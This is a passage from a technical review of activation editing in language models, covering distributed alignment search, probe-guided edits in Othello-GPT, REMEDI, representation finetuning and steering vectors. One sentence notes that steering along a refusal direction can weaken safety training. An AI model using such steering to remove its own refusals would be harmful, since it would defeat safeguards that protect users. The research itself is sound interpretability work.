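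Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers intuitive explanations that one would want to accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Part of the disagreement is over how to interpret two directions whose effects cancel. In the example, the swap along $(1,1)$ raises the second coordinate by 2, and a swap along $(1,-1)$ lowers it by 2. The model may therefore represent the information twice, with opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues admit this possibility but find it implausible. Their argument implies that such pairs exist in every MLP layer between two components that exchange the information, and training seems unlikely to put a perfectly balanced pair in each of them.

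Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose checking a learned direction by comparing its effect with the effect of swapping the entire activation at the same place. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the rest of the activation must have the opposite effect, as in the example. Such excesses were common. At the last activation before the output, DAS directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of the full swap on a sentiment task in six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap instead of maximizing the probability of the target answer. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the right direction, because the usual loss rewards large effects.

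The rotations described so far are linear. Geiger and colleagues' definition also allows nonlinear maps if they are invertible, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS in this general form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, sufficiently powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a perfect match with such maps would reveal nothing about the network. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result but assumes that the model stores information linearly. Without some assumption of this kind, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

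Makelov and colleagues showed that patching an MLP layer along one direction is approximately equivalent to making a rank-one change to the layer's second weight matrix, as ROME does. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never held the fact.

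## Gradient descent on activations in Othello-GPT

Researchers can check an activation edit exactly in Othello, because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If researchers change one disc in the model's representation of the board, they can work out the new legal moves and compare them with the model's predictions.

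Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are filled from the start). On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They trained another copy only on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on games it had never seen, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

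### Reading the board from the activations

From the activation of the latest move, the probes of Li and colleagues compute the probability that each square is black, white or empty:

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,x)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. These two-layer probes got 3.4% of squares wrong after layer 4 and 1.7% after layer 7. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong when trained on layer 7 of a network with random weights, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from what Othello-GPT learned rather than from the probe working out the board by itself.

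Linear probes, which have no hidden layer, had error rates of at least 20.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

### The edit, layer by layer

The intervention changes the state of one square and goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a partial game up to the end of layer 4, and take the activation $x$ of the latest move.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it, for example E6 black instead of white.
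3. Compute the probe's loss for that square, which is high while the probe still reads white, and lower it with several steps of gradient descent on $x$.
4. Put the new vector in place of the old one and let layer 5 compute its output.
5. Edit that output in the same way, and continue up to layer 8. The model then converts the last edited vector into its move predictions.

The edit must be repeated because it changes only the latest move's activation. The activations of earlier moves still reflect the original game, and attention in layer 5 copies information from them. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 again gave the original colour. The new colour persisted after further edits at later layers.

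*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that single-layer edits in the original experiments reduced the errors, though less than edits across several layers. It suggests that a future method might edit the activations of all tokens at one layer. Those activations together determine everything the later layers compute, so a complete edit there would leave no trace of the original board.

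The result also depends on the layer where the edits begin. In the earliest layers, the representation of the board is still unreliable, so editing it can do damage. If the edits begin too late, the probes decode the new board correctly, but too few layers remain to compute the moves that follow from it.

### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 edited boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Without an intervention, the model averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. Editing from layer 4 onward reduced the averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

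Under this scoring, every illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board means about 60 illegal moves over 1,000 boards, and at least 94% of the boards had none.

When a board is reachable, descent might produce an activation much like one from another game with the same position, and the model could repeat the moves it had learned to associate with that activation. Unreachable boards rule out this explanation, because no game leads to them and training cannot have associated any moves with them. The model must combine the states of separate squares in a way that also works for new combinations. Patching could not test this, because there is no game to copy the activation from. However, each unreachable board differs in just one square from the board of a legal game, so the test does not go far beyond the training data.

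The same edit can show which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell:

$$S_s = p_0 - p_s$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before the edit and $p_s$ is the probability after changing square $s$. Colouring the board by these values gives a latent saliency map. For the model trained on random play, the high values were almost always on the squares that made the move legal. For a model trained on championship games, many other squares also had high values, as one would expect if the model had learned something about strategy. The maps can miss discs that matter, though. If a move captures discs along two lines, it stays legal when an edit breaks one of them, so neither line gets a high value.

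### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly when each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 90.9% accurate after the first layer and at least 99% accurate from the fifth. Linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0% accuracy.

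The labels matter so much because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so a black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is. A linear probe for colour would have to reverse its direction every turn, which it cannot do. A two-layer probe can work out the colour by combining whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is.

Many discs never change colour, so a probe can score well without tracking captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a rule that records where each player has placed discs and ignores captures. The linear colour probe, at 74.5%, did worse than this rule. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the rule and perfect accuracy, so it must also read the results of captures.

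The table compares the average number of errors per board for gradient descent and for adding a probe direction, which Nanda and colleagues did at every layer. The first two rows show the test by Li and colleagues, and the rows below show those by Nanda and colleagues.

| Change to the board | Method | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
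| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Gradient descent | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Remove a disc | Addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30 | Addition | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a capture from the latest move | Subtraction of a "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 for changing colours is too small to matter. Addition worked better for removing discs. The last row comes from a separate probe that detects which discs the latest move has captured. Subtracting that probe's direction corrected most of the predictions, so the model uses this information too, but the edit worked less well than changing the disc itself.

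### Why descent and addition can give the same edit

A linear probe with two classes shows why the two methods can agree. Let the probability of "mine" be $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $w = (1,2)$ and $x = (-1,0)$. Then $w \cdot x = -1$ and $p = 0.27$, so the probe reads "yours". To change this, we minimise $-\log p$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial x} = -(1-p)\,w = -0.73\,(1,2)$$

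With a step size of 0.5, the new activation is

$$x' = (-1,0) + 0.5 \times 0.73 \times (1,2) \approx (-0.63,\ 0.73)$$

Now $w \cdot x' = 0.83$ and the probability is 0.70. A second step gives $(-0.48, 1.04)$ and a probability of 0.83. The steps get shorter as $p$ approaches 1, but each one is a multiple of $w$, so adding $0.52\,w$ once would have given the same vector as the two steps.

With three classes, the gradient is a linear combination of the differences between the three probe directions. The activation's path can bend as the probabilities change, but it stays within the space that those differences span. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, can move the activation out of this space.

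With a nonlinear probe, the direction depends on $x$. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, $a$, is positive if the disc on some square belongs to the player to move and negative if it belongs to the opponent. The second, $b$, is positive if black is to move and negative if white is. The disc is black whenever $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. A two-layer probe can detect this with the score

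$$s = |a+b| - |a-b|$$

which is positive for black and negative for white. At $(a,b) = (0.8,-1)$ the disc is white, and the gradient of $s$ is $(-2,0)$. Following it upward makes $a$ negative, so the disc now belongs to the opponent of white and is black, as intended. At $(1,-0.8)$ the disc is also white, but here the gradient is $(0,2)$. Following it changes $b$, the player to move, and leaves the disc's owner as it was. The probe reads "black" in both cases.

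### When descent changes only the probe's reading

The second edit satisfies the probe by the wrong means, and nothing in the loss prevents this. Descent might also change a part of the activation that the probe reads but the later layers ignore. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) had already raised this possibility in *What if This Modified That?*. They ran gradient descent through probes for sentence structure in BERT, adjusting the activations until a probe read one structure or another. For example, in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ... falling", the missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling and "was" if the dog's fall is a separate statement. In a BERT model trained to fill in missing words, the edits also changed which words the model preferred, which suggests that it used the structure. They found no such evidence in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, although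 its probes were highly accurate.

In Othello-GPT the predicted moves did change, so the later layers use at least part of what descent altered. It may still have altered other things as well. Li and colleagues tried to limit side effects with a penalty for changing the probe's reading of the other squares:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen square}} + \beta \sum_{\text{other squares}} \mathcal{L}$$

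When edits started at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty. With $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, so the penalty did not clearly help. The paper's appendix calls layer 5 the best starting layer, but the main text gives layer 4.

The scoring protects better against side effects because it covers every legal move on the board. An edit that also changed the player to move, or a second disc on which several moves depend, would produce many errors. Only side effects that leave the list of legal moves unchanged would go undetected.

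Ordinary text offers no such complete list of correct outputs, so researchers must look for side effects in other ways. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and checked the result with separate probes trained on different sentences from those used for the edit. Completeness measured how fully the edit changed the subject's number, and selectivity measured how well it preserved the number of another noun nearby. In the last layer, three gradient-based edits scored 0.73 to 0.89 on completeness and 0.37 to 0.40 on selectivity, compared with 1.00 and 0.72 for a linear edit. But in layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based edits balanced the two better than the linear edit did. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) recommends limiting the size of gradient-based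 changes to reduce the damage to other properties.

Gradient descent might also switch on a normally inactive pathway, like the dormant directions in the dispute over distributed alignment search. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, this can happen when an edited activation is unlike any the model computes for real inputs. The unreachable boards may be especially open to this objection, but a pathway with no role in normal play would have to produce the correct legal moves on at least 97% of 1,000 different boards, which is hard to believe unless it follows the rules of the game.

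Even so, a successful edit does not identify the exact direction the model uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) tests the addition method on models trained on games from more than one set of rules. Directions learned under one set of rules worked nearly as well on boards under another, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

### Where the model uses the board

A board state that a probe can read from the late layers may no longer affect the model's prediction. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited the activations of one layer at a time, compared the resulting predictions with those for the desired board, and averaged the results over 50 games. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were about 99.5% accurate.

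Research on individual neurons may explain this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite work by Singh and colleagues that places most neurons for the trapping rule in layers 5 and 6. An edit after those layers would be too late to change what the neurons compute.

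Hazineh and colleagues also found that they could read the board from a one-layer model, but that editing the board did not change the moves as expected. They concluded that the model does not use this information. But if they edited the output of its only layer, no later layer could have used the new board, so the edit would probably have failed whether or not the model uses the board.

The model also uses information other than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes first read the complete board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few squares are empty. Edits after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board still affects the final prediction. Hazineh and colleagues had less success with edits late in the game, perhaps because they edited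 only one layer at a time.

More recent studies have mostly extended what probes can decode. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work, but it does not show that the models use the board to choose moves. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can also distinguish legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT, but they have not yet tested whether changing an activation along the probes' directions makes the model predict an illegal move.

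How well a model represents the board depends on the games it was trained on. Cao and colleagues describe tests by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games. The model could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The successful edits in the table were all made to the model trained on random play, which included far more varied positions.

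Edits through probes also work in chess, though less reliably. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) changed the board represented inside a GPT model trained on chess games and scored the edits by the probability of legal moves. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features.

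## Learning a vector to add to the activations

In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues had to run gradient descent again for every board they edited. For REMEDI, Hernandez and colleagues run it only once, to train a map that turns statements into vectors. Other researchers optimise the vector directly, for a single sentence or a set of examples. Researchers can also get a vector without optimisation by averaging a model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. This takes much less computation and works better for some purposes.

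### How REMEDI turns a statement into a vector

Language models sometimes fail to use information in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a sentence about Anita's legal office, followed by "Anita has the occupation of". GPT-J continued with "a Licensed Practical Nurse", and added that she had been practising law for over 30 years. REMEDI can correct such errors by adding a vector that encodes the information to the activation for "Anita". It can also insert facts that conflict with the training data, for example that London Bridge is in Arizona.

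The first step is to run the model on a text that states the attribute and to average the activations over the attribute's tokens. With $h_{attr}$ for this average, the edit is

$$z = h_{entity} + W h_{attr} + b$$

Here $h_{entity}$ is the activation at the last token of the entity's name, in one layer, and $z$ replaces it. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every edit. They are needed because if the model's encoding of a phrase is simply added to the entity's activation, later layers may not treat that encoding as a property of the entity.

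Hernandez and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ on 5,000 examples, with the model's own weights frozen. Each example has a prompt, an entity, an attribute and a target text that should follow if the entity has the attribute. In their illustration, the prompt is "John went to work at", the attribute is "plays the oboe" and the target is "the concert hall". The loss has three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& -\log p(t_{tgt} \mid x, z) + \lambda_1 \log p(t_{prior} \mid x, z)\\ &+ \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i}, z)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)\end{aligned}$$

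The first term falls as the target $t_{tgt}$ becomes more probable, and the second falls as the old answer $t_{prior}$ becomes less probable. The second term matters for famous subjects. For example, GPT-J associates London Bridge so strongly with London that adding "Arizona" might not be enough to change its answer. Hernandez and colleagues dropped this term for people identified only by a first name, because the model has no old answer to remove. The third term compares the model's predictions with and without the edit at the tokens between the entity and the answer, which penalises vectors that make the model produce the target everywhere. On CounterFact, $\lambda_1$ was 1 and $\lambda_2$ was 10.

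### What the edits changed in GPT-J

The first test used short biographies from the internet. Hernandez and colleagues took one sentence from each, kept only the person's first name, and asked GPT-J to rank 28 occupations. With the sentence in the prompt, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first 55% of the time. Adding the vector that REMEDI computed from the same sentence raised this to 71%. When they removed the sentence from the prompt, accuracy was 66% with the vector and 5% without it, close to the 3.6% expected from guessing.

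The edit therefore worked better than having GPT-J read the same sentence in its prompt. However, $W$ had been trained on 5,000 biographies with known occupations, so some of the gain may come from learning which phrases go with which occupation. The unedited model had no opportunity to learn this. The edit also helps less in models that make better use of the prompt. With the sentence in the prompt, it raised Llama-2-13b's score only from 71% to 72%. Hernandez and colleagues note that GPT-4 handled most of their example prompts without any edit.

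The CounterFact experiments compared REMEDI with stating the new fact at the start of the prompt, and with replacing the subject's name with the name of another entity for which the new fact is true. They also compared it with fine-tuning and ROME, which change the weights.

| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 591.4 | 40.5 |
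| Name replaced | 79.9 | 100.0 | 613.3 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 598.8 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 381.3 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 620.1 | 27.0 |

Fluency measures the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in the generated text, and drops when the text is repetitive. Essence measures the overlap in words between the model's continuations of "[Entity] is" before and after the edit. REMEDI made the new fact more probable than the old one far more often than the prompt did, but it also changed more of what else the model generated about the subject. Its essence score is close to those of the two methods that edit weights.

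Some of this change is appropriate. After an edit that made the mathematician Leonhard Euler a figure in opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. Euler was born in Switzerland, but Venice is a better fit for an opera composer. Other changes only do damage, as when an edit gave Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin and GPT-J then described the dish as a Japanese anime series.

REMEDI gets a perfect neighbourhood score because it changes the activation of one named entity in one run, so a prompt about another entity goes through the unedited model. The first two methods in the table also score 100 for this reason. But the user has to decide, for every prompt, whether an edit applies and at which token. A question about "the tower from the 1962 World's Fair" doesn't name the Space Needle, so a search for the name would miss it. SCAN automates this decision with its stored triggers.

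Hernandez and colleagues interpret ROME's score of 79.1 to mean that it changed facts about related entities about 21% of the time. If this is the usual CounterFact score, their reading overstates the damage, because GPT-J gets some of those facts wrong before any edit.

The map generalises to attributes it wasn't trained on. For the 1,689 test records with such attributes, efficacy was 95.5, compared with 99.5 for the others. Essence was slightly better for the new attributes (26.5 versus 23.9), perhaps because $W$ had overfitted to the familiar ones.

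Hernandez and colleagues also used REMEDI to redefine common nouns, for example by editing the model's representation of olives so that they are made of metal. They measured how the edit changed the probability of features that people tend to associate with the added one, such as being shiny. REMEDI raised the probability of these related features by an average of 7.1 percentage points, while stating the added feature in the prompt raised it by 0.4. Unrelated features rose by only 0.2 points, so REMEDI did more than make the model repeat the target text.

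### Using the vectors to predict errors

The vector $d_{attr} = W h_{attr} + b$ can also serve as a probe. If GPT-J already represents London Bridge as being in London, the activation for the bridge should align more with the vector for "is located in London" than with the one for "is located in Arizona". Hernandez and colleagues predicted an error whenever

$$h_{entity}\cdot d_{distractor} > h_{entity}\cdot d_{attr}$$

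REMEDI predicted GPT-J's errors with an F1 score of 0.39 for facts from the training data and 0.42 for facts stated in the prompt. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted errors that were real) and recall (the share of real errors that were predicted). A detector trained on labelled examples of GPT-J's errors scored 0.94 for both kinds of fact.

A control with a randomly initialised GPT-J had F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.51, higher than REMEDI's. This is possible because F1 depends on how common errors are. If half of a model's answers are wrong, coin flips give an F1 of 0.5. The $\phi$ coefficient is more informative here because it is zero for predictions unrelated to the outcome. It was 0.26 and 0.24 for REMEDI, and 0.09 and 0.04 for the random model. The vectors therefore match something that GPT-J learned, but the match is too weak for a practical error detector. For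 facts stated in the prompt, $\phi$ was only 0.01 in GPT-2 XL and 0.07 in Llama-2-13b.

### One vector for one sentence

Subramani and colleagues trained each vector on a single sentence. They ran the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books. For 63 of the sentences, all eight resulting vectors reproduced the text exactly. The vectors for one sentence were closer to each other than to those for other sentences, and even their average nearly always reproduced the sentence. The steering vectors of Stoehr and colleagues, however, pointed in a different direction after each fit. Those vectors only had to switch the model from one answer to another, and probably many more vectors can do that than can reproduce a whole sentence.

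A vector that reproduces one sentence might simply store it. Its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, which is enough room for a 128-word text of about 900 bytes. Subramani and colleagues tested this possibility with shuffled sentences and random tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random tokens, so the vectors rely on the model's knowledge of English.

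By itself, such a vector produces only the sentence it was optimised to produce. Subramani and colleagues had more success transferring differences between averages of many vectors, for example to reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews. This method remained competitive with purpose-built models when they used only 10 sentences per class instead of 100. When they sampled 24 new vectors at random, with the same mean and spread as the optimised ones, only 5 produced complete sentences. The rest produced single tokens or phrases.

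### Representation finetuning

A fixed vector makes the same change to every activation. *ReFT* (2024) introduces representation finetuning, in which the change depends on the activation. Its main version, LoReFT, builds on distributed alignment search, which swaps some coordinates of an activation for those from another run. LoReFT replaces them with values computed by a learned function:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

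The $r$ rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$, while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss is the negative log-probability of the desired text, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

With a single direction $R = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation $h = (1, 2)$, the coordinate of $h$ along $R$ is 2.2. If the learned value $Wh + b$ is 0.2, the edit adds $-2.0\,(0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation becomes $(-0.2, 0.4)$. Its coordinate along $R$ is now 0.2, and its coordinate along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is still $-0.4$. If $W$ equals $R$, the formula reduces to $h + R^{\top}b$, which adds a fixed steering vector. If $W$ is zero, the edit always sets the coordinate along $R$ to $b$.

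LoReFT edits the activations of a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, in chosen layers. It is usually compared with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning low-rank changes to its weight matrices. On LLaMA-7B, the number of trained parameters was 0.031% of the model's total for LoReFT and 0.826% for LoRA.

| Task | Model | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, accuracy | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 |
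| Commonsense questions, accuracy | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Following instructions, win rate | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 |

The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, so the two columns don't come from one controlled experiment. LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, where the model must write out its reasoning before the answer. *ReFT* suggests that the edits' effect weakens as the generated text gets longer, which is plausible because they change only the prompt's activations.

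These edits carry over to new inputs much better than a vector trained for one sentence. One set of edits, trained on a mixture of eight commonsense datasets, improved results on unseen questions from all eight. The instruction-following experiments also tested new inputs, since their training and test prompts came from different collections. *COLD-Steer* (2026) objects that representation finetuning and trained steering vectors need many labelled examples and repeated passes over them. However, LoReFT reached a win rate of 81.9% with 1,000 examples, slightly above LoRA with the full dataset. Training took 18 minutes on one GPU.

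*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) points out that LoReFT needs at least twice as many parameters as a steering vector at the same place. Good results are also weak evidence of how the model normally works. *ReFT* suggests that the edits may create new causal pathways, much as Makelov and colleagues argued about distributed alignment search.

### What the mean difference optimises

Researchers can also compute a vector without a backward pass. They pair texts that show a behaviour with texts that show its opposite, for example one question followed by two different answers, and average the differences between their activations:

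$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) takes pairs of contrasting prompts and adds the mean difference between their activations. ActAdd, which Turner and colleagues used with "Love" and "Hate", uses a single pair. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) tests a version of Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) that trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, then adds the classifier's weight vector. This version therefore uses gradient descent, but on the classifier's loss rather than the language model's.

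Im and Li proved that the mean difference is the best vector for one objective, the average squared distance between $h^{-}+v$ and $h^{+}$. With $d = h^{+}-h^{-}$ and $\bar d$ for its mean, this distance splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|d - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|d - \bar d\|^2 + \|\bar d - v\|^2$$

Only the second part depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar d$. Gradient descent on this loss would therefore also find the mean difference. But the loss measures only distances between activations, so another vector may change the model's output more. The mean difference may also fit none of the pairs. If half the pairs differ by $(4,0)$ and the other half by $(0,4)$, the mean difference is $(2,2)$, and adding it moves no negative example to its positive counterpart.

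Im and Li then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on two-option questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking. Average accuracy was 75% with the mean difference, 57% with ITI, and 53% with a third method that uses the direction along which the differences vary most. Since refusal is one of the behaviours, this kind of steering can weaken safety training as well as reinforce it.

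The gap may partly reflect the length of the vectors. Im and Li multiplied each vector by at most 3. In their illustration, ITI's vector points in roughly the right direction but is much too short. The third method's vectors always have length one before scaling, though a plot of the activations for one behaviour shows that the direction was wrong too. None of these methods optimises the vector for the model's output.

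### Comparisons with vectors trained on the output

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included such a vector in a much larger comparison. It used 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma-2 models, with example texts written by another language model. For each concept, methods could use 72 texts that express it and 72 that don't. A supervised steering vector is trained to maximise the probability of the texts that express the concept, which is the objective of Subramani and colleagues applied to many texts at once. *AxBench* also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. During training, the detection scores in the text determine how much of the vector to add.

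A language model then rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent response full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge still scores 0 if it ignores the instruction.

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 was the only vector method competitive with them, so training a vector on the output was not enough. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ReFT-r1 and the mean difference. The order was different for detecting a concept, where the mean difference was among the best methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this result in *Steering LLMs?*, where they brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score on *AxBench* by using labelled data to choose and name the features.

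In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), the comparison separates the information used to build a vector from the way of combining it. The tests cover 15 tasks and ten models. In a sentence where "she" is the next word and "he" the alternative, one can compare either the activations for the two words or the gradients of their losses. If each loss is a negative log-probability, the difference between the gradients is

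$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(\text{she}) - \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(\text{he}) = -\nabla_h \log\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

For a small edit, subtracting a multiple of this vector from the activations is the fastest way to make "she" more likely relative to "he". Averaging this vector over many sentences gives a reusable direction that resembles a single step of gradient descent on all of them.

Averages of activations detected the concept best, but gradient-based methods were better at changing the output. Most of this advantage did not depend on editing weights, since it remained when Drechsel and Herbold used gradients with respect to activations. Learning the direction with a small encoder and decoder instead of averaging made detection worse and did not consistently improve the edits.

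Timing may explain part of the difference. Before "he" or "she" appears, the model's activations are the same for both, so the mean difference has to be computed from activations after the word. But an edit has to act before the word, where gradients are available. Drechsel and Herbold tested the effect of position with sparse autoencoders. Choosing features from before the word improved the edits in most models, but the edits still worked much less well than those from the gradient methods.

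Sometimes neither approach finds a useful direction. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, for example, it should find $10 \times 50 - 75$, and it can backtrack after a dead end. Near the end of an attempt, linear probes could tell successful attempts from failed ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure.)

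Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised to make a correct final answer more probable. None of these consistently improved its reasoning, possibly because each puzzle needs different operations, which a fixed vector cannot specify. The optimised vectors in the residual stream and the MLP layers were also little more similar to the probe weights and mean differences than random vectors would be.

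### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying all of them on data kept apart from the final test. This takes little compute for mean differences, because one run of the model yields the activations of every layer, but optimised vectors need separate training for each layer. Hernandez and colleagues trained a REMEDI map for every layer of GPT-J and compared them on 1,000 records. They chose layer 1 for CounterFact, where early layers worked best, and layer 12 for the biographies, where the early and middle layers differed little.

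Subramani and colleagues got the best recovery by adding the vector in the middle of the network. They measured recovery by BLEU, which compares short sequences of words and is 100 for an exact copy. Adding the vector at every token gave a score of 100 in layer 6 of 12, but only 34 at the embeddings and 7 just before the output. They attribute the low scores to the embeddings holding only low-level information and to very little computation remaining after the last layer.

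The best layer often depends more on the model than on the behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the best layer was much the same across many datasets, and used layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Im and Li also chose layer 13. This does not hold for every kind of edit, since REMEDI uses different layers for two tasks in GPT-J.

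The strength of the added vector also needs to be chosen on data separate from the test data. Im and Li tried six multipliers from 0.5 to 3 on validation questions. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. Measuring only whether the target concept appears would favour the strongest setting, so their score also includes relevance to the instruction and fluency.

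A vector that is too weak leaves the text unchanged. When Subramani and colleagues tried to turn "the taste is excellent!" into a negative review, multiplying the vector by 0.5 or 1.0 had no effect. At 1.5 the model wrote "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant." A larger multiplier does not always make the text worse, but repeated words and phrases became common at high values.

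REMEDI has no separate strength setting, because training determines the vector's length as well as its direction. On CounterFact, the added vectors were often many times longer than the activations they changed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later attention layers may pick up the new attribute only if the vector is long. Some failures resemble those caused by steering too strongly. After an edit that made the footballer Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback, GPT-J described his greatest strength as "quarterback quarterback quarterback quarterback". But GPT-J sometimes also repeated itself without REMEDI, when the new fact was only in the prompt. Repetition therefore points to excessive strength only if the unedited model writes normally on the same prompt.

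## Writing one fact into the weights with ROME

With REMEDI, the user has to decide for every prompt whether an edit applies. ROME removes that decision by changing one weight matrix so that the MLP layer itself outputs the new vector whenever the model processes the subject's name. To calculate the change, Meng and colleagues treat the matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors.

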